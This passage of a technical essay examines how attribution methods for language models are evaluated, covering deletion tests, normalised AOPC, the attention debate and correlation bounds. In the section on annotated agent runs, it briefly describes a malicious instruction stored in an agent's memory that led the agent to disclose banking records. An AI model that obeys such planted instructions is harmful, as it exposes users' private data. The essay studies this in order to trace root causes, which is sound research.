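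Each rule was correct in half of the questions. If leave-one-out always succeeded when the default was wrong and picked one of the ten examples at random when the default was right, it would succeed 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time, which is close to the results. This explanation is incomplete, because leave-one-out succeeded 92% of the time on one of the two kinds of puzzle where the default was weaker and 51% on the other. On both kinds, the model was right about two-thirds of the time under one rule and one-third under the other.

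I don't think the missed cases show that leave-one-out fails to measure what the output depended on. The decisive example determines which answer is correct, but if the model would have given the same answer without it, the output didn't depend on it. The known answer identifies the example that decides the puzzle, and that is also the example the model depended on only when the model has no strong default.

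*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* raises the same problem with facts. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model has already learned its content. The paper's benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages, three from documents used to fine-tune the model and three from documents left out. For each of four attribution methods, the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

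The paper treats this as a fault because a passage still supports the answer after the model has learned the fact. That is a fair complaint if we want to know which passages a reader could use to verify the answer, but if we want to know whether the output depended on the passage, the score *should* fall when the output no longer depends on it. The benchmark's labels also record only which set of documents a passage came from. The model may have failed to learn a passage from the first set, or may have already learned the contents of one from the second set before fine-tuning.

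### Annotated agent runs

An AI agent works in many steps, such as reading files, calling tools and writing notes to itself. If it does something harmful, we may want to know which earlier step led to it. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 records of agents at work and annotated each with an action to explain and a single root cause of that action. In one record, an instruction stored in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records several steps later. Language models helped write and check the annotations, with human review.

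They compared the annotations with two scores based on the probability of the action. Leave-one-out removes one earlier step at a time. Incremental attribution instead reveals the steps in order and credits each with the rise in log probability when it appears:

$$s_i = \log P(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log P(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Here *y* is the action and $c_1, \dots, c_i$ are the steps so far. The table shows how often each method ranked the annotated cause first. I added a column for a rule that uses no probabilities and always picks the step just before the action as the cause. I calculated its results from the number of records in which that step was the annotated cause.

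| Action to explain | Records | Leave-one-out | Incremental | Blame the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the user's task | 409 | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 54% | 34% | 36% |
| Refusing for safety | 409 | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 54% | 37% | 38% |

Incremental attribution did no better overall than the simple rule. Leave-one-out did clearly better, but mostly because it was so accurate in cases the simple rule also got right. It found 92% of the causes that came immediately before the action but only 30% of those further back. Incremental attribution found 32% of the more distant causes, so leave-one-out's large overall lead over it comes entirely from the nearby ones.

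Leave-one-out may miss distant causes because agents repeat earlier content. If a malicious instruction leads an agent to write "I will now send the records", deleting the instruction leaves that sentence in place, so sending the records remains probable. Results for some unsafe actions fit this explanation. Their annotations mark the root cause, the steps that spread an attacker's influence, and the steps that carried out the harm. Leave-one-out's top three steps included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the harm, depending on the source of the agent records, but only 21% to 29% of those that spread the influence.

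The action's probability may have depended most on the agent's own last few sentences. In that case, leave-one-out is faithful but doesn't measure what the annotators meant by a root cause. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* warns against the "self-attribution fallacy", which is treating a high score for text the model wrote itself as evidence of which part of the prompt mattered. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some records have other plausible causes, so a method can lose marks for a reasonable answer.

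### When surface cues predict the annotation

My extra column is a crude version of a check that Xu and Gao (2026) ran on three other benchmarks in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. In those benchmarks, a language model judge reads the record of a failed run and names the step or agent at fault. The audit concerns judges' written answers rather than probability scores, but it applies to the annotations that both kinds of method would have to match.

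The Who&When Pro benchmark has known answers because its developers inserted an error at a chosen step. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step from the agents' written reasoning alone in all 311 runs of one agent and 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read the entire run, found it in 59% of the first agent's runs. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a judge checked the steps against each other.

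An even simpler cue worked for the first agent. Its steps after the inserted error contained no written reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. Judges fine-tuned on these annotations scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning with relevant text, leaving the error where it was. Two judges without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 percentage points. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99, evidently because they had learned to find where the reasoning stopped.

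The inserted errors may also have been obvious from their own wording, in which case the classifier was detecting real mistakes. Xu and Gao say their tests can't distinguish this from the classifier detecting traces left by the insertion process.

The choice of metric can also make a useless method look good. On the Aegis benchmark, where several agents can be at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only exactly correct answers counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

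### From planted clues to natural evidence

Planted clues are usually easier to find than natural ones because they predict the label perfectly, appear in one known place and have no close substitutes. A method that finds them may fail even on slightly harder clues in the same data. For the LSTM on long film reviews, the precision of gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the planted token mattered only in combination with a second token.

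AFTraj, another benchmark in Xu and Gao's audit, gives the most direct comparison of planted and natural evidence. It mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 that agents made on their own. A classifier that saw one turn at a time located 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48% and 55%. Each located 82 of the 163 errors, so this large difference doesn't show in the overall scores. Some of the difference may be due to the type of task, because all the coding errors were inserted and the natural errors came from other kinds of work. Within the one type of task that had plenty of natural errors, the classifier's gap between inserted and natural errors fell from 46 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

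A failure on planted clues is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't find a token that always determines the label, we have little reason to trust it with subtler evidence in the same kind of model. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which researchers train a model similar to the real one that must use a known feature, and check that the method finds it before using it to explain the real model. A method should at least pass this test, which works best if the planted feature resembles the suspected one and the data also contains decoys, such as the useless articles in the beer reviews. In their work on tracing facts to training documents, Yu and colleagues used irrelevant documents in the format of the test questions as decoys, and added as many of them as there were documents stating the facts.

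Another method is to make small edits to natural text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this method to check its own test of whether scores for features inside a model are faithful. On ordinary film reviews, a correlation near zero could mean that the scores are unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness. The researchers therefore take sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and pair each with a copy that lacks only that word. They exclude sentences with two such words because the remaining word would still carry the sentiment.

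"Spielberg directed this dull film" would qualify if the list included "dull" but not "Spielberg". Deleting "dull" should make the model's prediction more positive, and we can check this by running the model. We would then know the direction of one word's effect in a natural sentence, but not the correct score for "Spielberg", which a reader would leave off the list even if the model treats it as praise.

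## Do deletion tests confirm the scores independently?

Planted clues take effort to build, so most papers check attribution scores with a deletion test. Researchers remove the words that a method scored highest and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They treat a large fall as evidence that the scores are faithful. A leave-one-out score is also calculated by removing a word and measuring the change in probability, so the test partly repeats the calculation that produced the score.

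### Four deletion metrics

Suppose a model labels the review "A dull, tedious and badly acted film" as "negative". Here are invented probabilities after we delete some of three words and leave the rest of the review alone:

| Words deleted | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0 |
| "dull" or "tedious" | 0.95 | 0 |
| "badly" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "badly" and one of the other two | 0.90 | 0.05 |
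| "dull" and "tedious" | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0.05 for "badly" and 0 for "dull" and "tedious", which carry the same evidence.

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when we delete the top-scored words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words, and lower is better. If *R* is the set of top-scored words, $x_{-R}$ is the input without them and $x_R$ is the input with only them, then

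$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{-R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

If we select one word, leave-one-out picks "badly", which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. A method that picks "dull" instead gets a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Leave-one-out therefore does better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

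The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids having to choose how many words to select. We delete the words one at a time, starting with the highest score, and average the falls. For *N* words,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-\text{top } i})\big]$$

If leave-one-out ranks the words "badly", "dull", "tedious", its AOPC is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45)/3 = 0.18.

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. We delete a random set of words, add up their scores to predict the fall, and square the error:

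$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\Big(\sum_{j \in R} s_j - \big[f(x) - f(x_{-R})\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The result depends heavily on how many words we delete at once. The table compares leave-one-out with Shapley values, which are 0.20 for "dull", 0.20 for "tedious" and 0.05 for "badly":

| Words deleted at once | Infidelity of leave-one-out | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
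| one | 0 | 0.027 |
| two | 0.053 | 0.027 |
| three | 0.160 | 0 |

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced infidelity, shows that many existing attribution methods minimise it, each for a different way of altering the input, so the choice of deletions can determine which method scores best.

### When the test repeats the score

If an explanation selects only one word, its comprehensiveness is $f(x) - f(x_{-j})$, which is that word's leave-one-out score. So if the deletion test removes words in the same way and measures the same output as the score does, deleting the word with the highest score will, by definition, cause the largest fall of any single deletion.

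Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, similarly write that Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion tests based on probability. They instead measured how often the predicted label changed, which weakens Value Zeroing's advantage.

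But the guarantee covers only the first deletion. In our example, the ranking "dull", "tedious", "badly" has an AOPC of (0 + 0.40 + 0.45)/3 = 0.28, well above the 0.18 for leave-one-out's ranking. Deleting several words tests whether the effects of single deletions predict their joint effect, and leave-one-out can fail that test.

Gradients and surprisal are computed without deleting words, so a good result on a deletion test is independent evidence that the output depended on the words they ranked highly. But a deletion test that compares gradients with leave-one-out favors leave-one-out, which also scores words by deleting them.

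### The evaluation of Probabilistic Attribution

Probabilistic Attribution compares a response's probability with its average probability over everything that might replace a token. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated it on seven prompts and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using infidelity, normalised AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They compared it with five other methods, including LIME, ReAGent and occlusion (a form of leave-one-out). They report that it did better than the others or came close "in most cases".

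The metrics measure an output, which Shilpika and colleagues say is often the log probability of the response given the prompt. The score also starts from this log probability. Their deletion test replaces tokens instead of removing them, which makes it even more similar to the score.

Because of this overlap, a token with a high score is bound to produce a large average fall in log probability on one kind of test. Suppose the test replaces one token at random, choosing each replacement with the weights used to compute the score. The average fall is then always at least as large as the token's score, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the earlier example, "dull" scored 0.39 for the response "negative", and the average fall over its three possible replacements is 0.62.

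The evaluation is still informative because the guarantee doesn't cover replacing several tokens together or rule out that low-scoring tokens matter. A predictable token scores near zero even if an unexpected replacement would ruin the response, so a method that scored such tokens higher could have outperformed Probabilistic Attribution. The results suggest that these near-zero scores didn't seriously hurt Probabilistic Attribution's performance on these prompts.

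The deletion tests are weaker evidence that the method is better than its rivals. Six models and seven prompts make only 42 combinations, and some were missing for ReAGent because it wouldn't run on the Llama model. The method also needs thousands of times as many model runs as occlusion, so coming close to occlusion's results is not much of an advantage.

The evaluation also can't show that the score measures importance in any sense other than an effect on the response's probability. Testing the score on planted clues would be more informative. Shilpika and colleagues suggest using the score as a baseline for choosing the settings of other attribution methods. Those methods would then agree with the score more, including about predictable words, so their agreement would no longer independently support it.

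### Searching for the best result

If a good explanation is one that does well on a deletion test, we can skip the attribution method and search for the words that give the best result. Hase and colleagues did this with a method called Parallel Local Search:

1. Pick a random set of words of the permitted size and compute its comprehensiveness or sufficiency.
2. Try a similar set that the search hasn't tried before.
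3. Switch to the new set if its result is better, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.
4. Run ten of these searches in parallel and keep the best set.

They compared it with LIME and with random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. Each method had a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation. The table gives results for ordinary BERT classifiers, in percentage points and averaged over several explanation lengths:

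| Dataset and metric | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Medical evidence, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Yes/no questions, sufficiency (lower is better) | 2.2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Medical evidence, sufficiency (lower is better) | −16.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, although it isn't based on any theory of which words matter. It did better because it could use the sufficiency metric to choose among candidate explanations. These results show that LIME's explanations were far from the best possible on these tests. They can't show that the search found the words the model relied on in any sense beyond what the metric measures, because the same metric guided the search.

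The negative sufficiency figures mean that the model became more confident when given only the selected words. On the medical questions, its confidence rose by about 21 points. This could happen if the search kept the evidence for the answer and dropped the evidence against it. An explanation like that would mislead readers about how close the decision was.

A search can also exploit the model's reactions to unfamiliar text. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Parallel Local Search achieved a sufficiency of −1.7 for ordinary models and a worse 14.2 for models trained on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1 when the inputs are unfamiliar. They accept optimising the metrics directly only for models trained on incomplete inputs.

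### A test that matched the method

Input marginalization averages over BERT's suggestions for a missing word. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and reported that it beat two versions of leave-one-out, one that replaced the word with zeros and another that used an unknown-word token. But their deletion test also used BERT to replace words.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced that result, then added a version of leave-one-out that deletes the word outright and a test that does the same. Both tests remove up to 20% of the words and measure the area under the curve of the remaining probability, so lower is better:

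| Dataset | Test | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | Deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scored best on the test that removed words the same way the method did. Pham and colleagues argue that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias. They also compared the methods on four measures that avoid this bias, including agreement with human highlights, and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than plain deletion.

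For one of the four measures, a sanity check, Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights and measured how much the scores changed. A word's score switched sign 62% of the time with input marginalization and 71% with leave-one-out. In "hot air balloons", all three words kept scores near zero however the weights changed, because BERT can predict each word from the other two. Pham and colleagues call this a major theoretical flaw. It is one if the score is meant to show how the classifier uses the word "hot", but not if the aim is to measure the effect of not knowing the word.

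Replacing words with BERT's suggestions did improve LIME, which deletes about half the words at once. LIME's deletions lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points when Pham and colleagues deleted a single word. Unnatural text is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for tests that delete many words than for leave-one-out scores.

### Methods that keep more words

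Tests that delete a fixed number of top-ranked words ignore the sizes of the scores. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, also proposed soft tests that use them. In soft sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept. If it isn't kept, the test sets its numerical representation to zero. In soft comprehensiveness, the same word has an 80% chance of being removed. Both tests then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

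The trouble is that a method can do well on soft sufficiency by giving every word a high score. Most of the text then stays in place, and the output barely changes. Huang and Chan found this pattern when they applied the original test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
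| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second because they kept the most words.

To correct this, Huang and Chan fix the expected share of words kept, π. They raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose four words score 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.30. To keep half the words on average, we raise each score to the power α = 0.5, which gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The words stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected share of them. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

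With the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency for both main models tested, Llama and Mistral, as we would expect from a sound test. The correction worked less well for comprehensiveness, where random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. Either some of those methods are poor, or the test does not reliably distinguish good scores from bad ones.

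Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, this lead came from one dataset, BoolQ, where values ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, while no value on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would have come fourth for that model. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM should use by trying five settings on the same metrics, separately for each dataset and model, which is a mild form of searching for the best result.

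### Do the metrics agree with each other?

If several metrics favour the same method, their agreement may look like confirmation. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 attribution methods on models that read scanned documents, using 17 metrics, four models and eight datasets. It then measured how well the metrics agreed by computing Spearman correlations between their rankings.

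AOPC, sufficiency and three other faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another, but infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity is either 0 or 1, and it was nearly always 0 because a tiny irregularity in the deletion curve fails the test. Infidelity gave almost the same value to most methods. This version of infidelity added noise to the inputs instead of removing words, so the infidelity result may not apply to the version defined above.

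Saifullah and colleagues suggest that agreement among the metrics can increase confidence in the results. It does make a ranking less likely to depend on the details of one formula. But the metrics that agreed all measure how the same output changes when features are removed, and they used the same feature groups and replacement values as the attribution methods. Occlusion, which also removes features in this way, ranked as the most faithful method. It may well be the best choice for these models, but the tests favored it, and agreement among five correlated metrics can't remove that advantage.

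The three methods that did best overall (occlusion, attention weights and integrated gradients) often ranked different features as most important. For one document classifier, up to 80% of the top features by attention weight came from the page image, while the top features by integrated gradients came mainly from the text.

Metrics can also give wrong scores to explanations known to be right. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four metrics to explanations with perfect fidelity, and none gave a perfect result. Infidelity, one of the four, should have been 0 but averaged 6.0 and reached 481.

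We shouldn't expect full agreement, since different metrics test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, as happened with "badly" and "dull". They argue that researchers must justify their choice of metric by how people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice US lenders must send rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons. They find that the rules and purpose of these notices determine some choices in a test but not others.

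### Normalising, retraining and masking

Researchers have three main ways to improve deletion tests, and each has a cost.

The first is to normalise AOPC, because the best possible value differs between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. One uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every feature equals 1, the weights are exactly the right scores, yet they give an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature. In real classifiers, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared models without allowing for this difference.

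They rescale each value using the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could achieve:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both simple models then score 1. In our film review, the lowest possible AOPC is 0.17 and the highest is 0.28, so leave-one-out's score falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

Finding the exact limits means trying every ordering, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 words. Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search that extends only the most promising orderings. It needs about 2,000 model runs for 20 words if it keeps five orderings at a time, although one of their datasets required 1,000 at a time. Normalising makes models easier to compare, but it rescales all methods' scores on a given input in the same way, so it can't change which of two methods scores better on that input or remove any bias towards leave-one-out.

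The second option is to remove the top-scored words from the training data and train a new model. If the words mattered, the new model should be less accurate. This test doesn't reuse the probabilities that produced the scores, and the new model is familiar with the shortened text. Pham and colleagues used it on film reviews, training five models for each setting. The table shows their average accuracy, where lower means the scores found more useful words:

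| Words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Both methods clearly beat random removal, so their scores didn't just reflect how the original model reacted to broken sentences. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Pham and colleagues made six such comparisons, including those where BERT replaced the words, so one result this strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

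Retraining takes a lot of compute and would rarely be practical for a large language model. Hase and colleagues also point out that it evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't be used to check whether one particular explanation is right.

The new model can also learn from words that the old one did not use. Suppose the original model relied on "dull" but not on "tedious". Removing "dull" from every review might barely reduce the new model's accuracy, because it could learn to use "tedious" instead. The test would then count against a score that correctly marked "dull" as important. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) deals with this by removing words and retraining repeatedly, so that redundant words also disappear from the data. However, the results show more about which words matter in the data than about which ones the original model used.

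The third option is the training on masked text described earlier, which lets researchers test individual explanations without relying on unfamiliar inputs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data for this. The test still isn't independent of leave-one-out, because masking the top-scored word produces the largest single-word fall by definition.

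## What does agreement between two importance measures prove?

Researchers also test importance scores by comparing them with each other, but two scores can agree even if both are wrong. So if a new method ranks the words of a review in much the same order as an established one, that is weaker evidence that the new method is faithful than researchers may assume.

### The argument over attention

The best-known comparison of this kind concerned attention weights, which set how much information a model takes from each word. Researchers had often explained a model's output by highlighting the words with the largest weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice by measuring Kendall's tau between attention weights and two other scores, one based on gradients and one on leaving words out. They also changed the weights to see whether the prediction changed.

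Attention correlated only weakly with the other scores, and very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces one of their examples. The text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The model attended mostly to the second "garden", but moving that attention to the first one barely changed the output. This isn't very surprising, since the word is the same in both places.

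Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are "themselves insufficient" for interpreting a model, but thought it worthwhile to compare attention weights with them because we know what those scores measure. However, they held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients, so their gradient scores left out any effect a word has by changing where the model attends. This is one reason to expect the gradient scores and attention weights to disagree.

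Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input, without using the part of the network that normally computes them, so the test didn't show that a trained model could produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were closer to the originals than Jain and Wallace's. They also excluded any dataset on which attention didn't improve accuracy. According to Chaszczewicz, they accepted the correlation test as valid.

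Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in and reliance on a model, using only tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance. They concluded that attention still couldn't serve as an explanation. Their result concerns usefulness to people, so it doesn't settle whether attention is faithful. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolate a part of the attention weights that they find necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

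### Five methods that rarely agree

Neely and colleagues questioned the correlation test, which they call "agreement as evaluation". If low agreement with other methods counts against attention, those methods should agree with each other. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on five datasets. DeepLIFT scores a word by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input. Grad-SHAP approximates Shapley values using integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP does so using DeepLIFT.

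They applied the methods to two kinds of classifier: a BiLSTM like the one in Jain and Wallace's study, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These are the average values of tau:

| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five methods with each other | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Attention with the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly more than they agreed with each other. Anyone who rejected attention for its low agreement would therefore have to reject the other methods too, or explain why one of them is right.

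Agreement also depended heavily on the model. On short film reviews, tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. A researcher who tested only the BiLSTM might have thought the two methods confirmed each other.

The BiLSTM was a poor model for testing attention. When Neely and colleagues replaced its learned attention with equal weights for every word, its accuracy on long film reviews was 87.4%, compared with 87.2% with the learned weights. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, that dataset shouldn't count as a test of attention. Attention mattered more in DistilBERT, where equal weights lowered accuracy on sentence pairs from 87.1% to 77.0%.

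Neely, Schouten and colleagues conclude that correlation can't measure a method's quality unless we know the true ranking. In their 2021 paper, they recommend diagnostic tests instead. In the extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they recommend having people check whether explanations match their intuition, which would test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### How much a correlation guarantees

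When we know that score A is fairly good and that score B correlates with it, we can work out how good B must be if the correlation is Pearson's. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and it is 1 when plotting one score against the other gives a rising straight line.

Subtract the average from each list of scores and treat the list as an arrow, with one dimension for each word. Pearson's correlation is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If the angle from B to A is α and the angle from A to the true importance is β, the angle from B to the truth can't be more than α + β. Let *r* be the correlation between A and B, and *s* the correlation between A and the truth. The correlation between B and the truth, ρ, must satisfy

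$$\rho \ge rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

When *r* and *s* are positive, this lower limit is above zero only if $r^2 + s^2 > 1$. Changing the minus sign before the square root to a plus gives the upper limit. Here are two examples:

| A with B | A with the truth | Possible range for B with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 to 1.00 |

If score A has a correlation of 0.6 with true importance, and score B has a correlation of 0.6 with A, then B could be perfectly correlated with true importance or negatively correlated with it. Correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of scores, after subtracting each set's mean, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. The angle between B and true importance can therefore be as small as 0 degrees or as large as 106, and any angle above 90 degrees means a negative correlation.

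The same limit applies to Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's correlation between ranks. Kendall's tau has a tighter limit because it is based on counting pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that two rankings disagree on 20% of pairs. If A disagrees with B on 20% of pairs and with the truth on 20%, B can disagree with the truth on at most 40%, so its tau with the truth is at least 0.2. In general, if A's tau is *r* with B and *s* with the truth, B's tau with the truth is at least *r* + *s* − 1. The average tau between two methods in Neely and colleagues' study was 0.27. At that level, A's tau with the truth would have to exceed 0.73 to guarantee that B's was positive.

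We rarely know *s*, because that would require knowing the true importance, and then we could test B directly. Without *s*, even perfect agreement doesn't show that B is accurate, because two copies of the same wrong score also have a correlation of 1.

### Agreement from a shared cause

These are worst cases, and agreement is more informative if the two scores make unrelated errors. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with true importance. For example, if each of those correlations is 0.8, we would expect the scores to correlate with each other at 0.64.

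But we would also see a correlation of 0.64 if the two measures each correlated at 0.8 with word rarity and neither had anything to do with importance. This could easily happen, because surprisal tends to be high for rare names such as "Xanthippe", even when they don't affect the answer. Such names also tend to split into several tokens, so a method that adds up the sizes of a word's token scores may also give them high scores.

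If we suspect a particular cause, we can measure it and calculate how much agreement remains without it. With *u* for rarity, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AB \cdot u} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{Au}\, r_{Bu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{Au}^2)(1-r_{Bu}^2)}}$$

In our example, the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/0.36 = 0, so rarity accounts for all the agreement. If the two scores had correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.64, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and something besides rarity would have to explain the remaining agreement.

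A shared probability can have the same effect. Suppose we score words in many prompts, once by deleting them and once by masking them. Both scores start from the probability *p* of the answer to the full prompt:

$$A = p - p_{\text{deleted}}, \qquad B = p - p_{\text{masked}}$$

If the three probabilities were unrelated and varied equally from prompt to prompt, A and B would still have a correlation of 0.5, because *p* contributes half the variance in each. Real probabilities would be related, but sharing *p* can still make a correlation pooled over many prompts too high. Within a single prompt, *p* is constant, so it can't create any agreement.

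Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a shared cause of agreement in real data. They compared the log-odds that different language models gave to the answers to yes/no questions about short passages. The squared Pearson correlation (*r*²) between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 among those whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no. Much of the overall agreement came from both models often answering correctly.

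Two measures can also agree because their algorithms are similar. Neely and colleagues therefore left pairs such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP out of their averages. That pair had a tau of 0.97 for the BiLSTM on short film reviews. The deletion metrics in the previous section agreed partly because they altered the inputs in the same way.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed this problem for psychological tests in 1959. Two anxiety questionnaires may give similar results because both measure anxiety, or because some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks. Campbell and Fiske therefore required two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure correlates less with measures of other things, even those that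 use the same method.

To apply this to importance scores, we need at least two methods and two things to measure. We could ask a model two questions about each review, whether it is positive or negative and whether it is about a film or a play. "Dull" should matter more for the first question and "film" for the second. We then score every word for both questions, once by leave-one-out and once with gradients. Here are two invented sets of correlations:

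| Scores compared | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and gradients, same question | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out for both questions | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out for one question, gradients for the other | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A paper that reported only the first row would make the two results look equally convincing. In the bad result, leave-one-out gives similar scores whatever question we ask, and the gradients agree with it almost as well when the questions differ. Leave-one-out may be detecting which deletions break the grammar, and the gradients may be responding to something related.

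Surprisal fails this test if both questions come after the review, because its scores are then the same for both.

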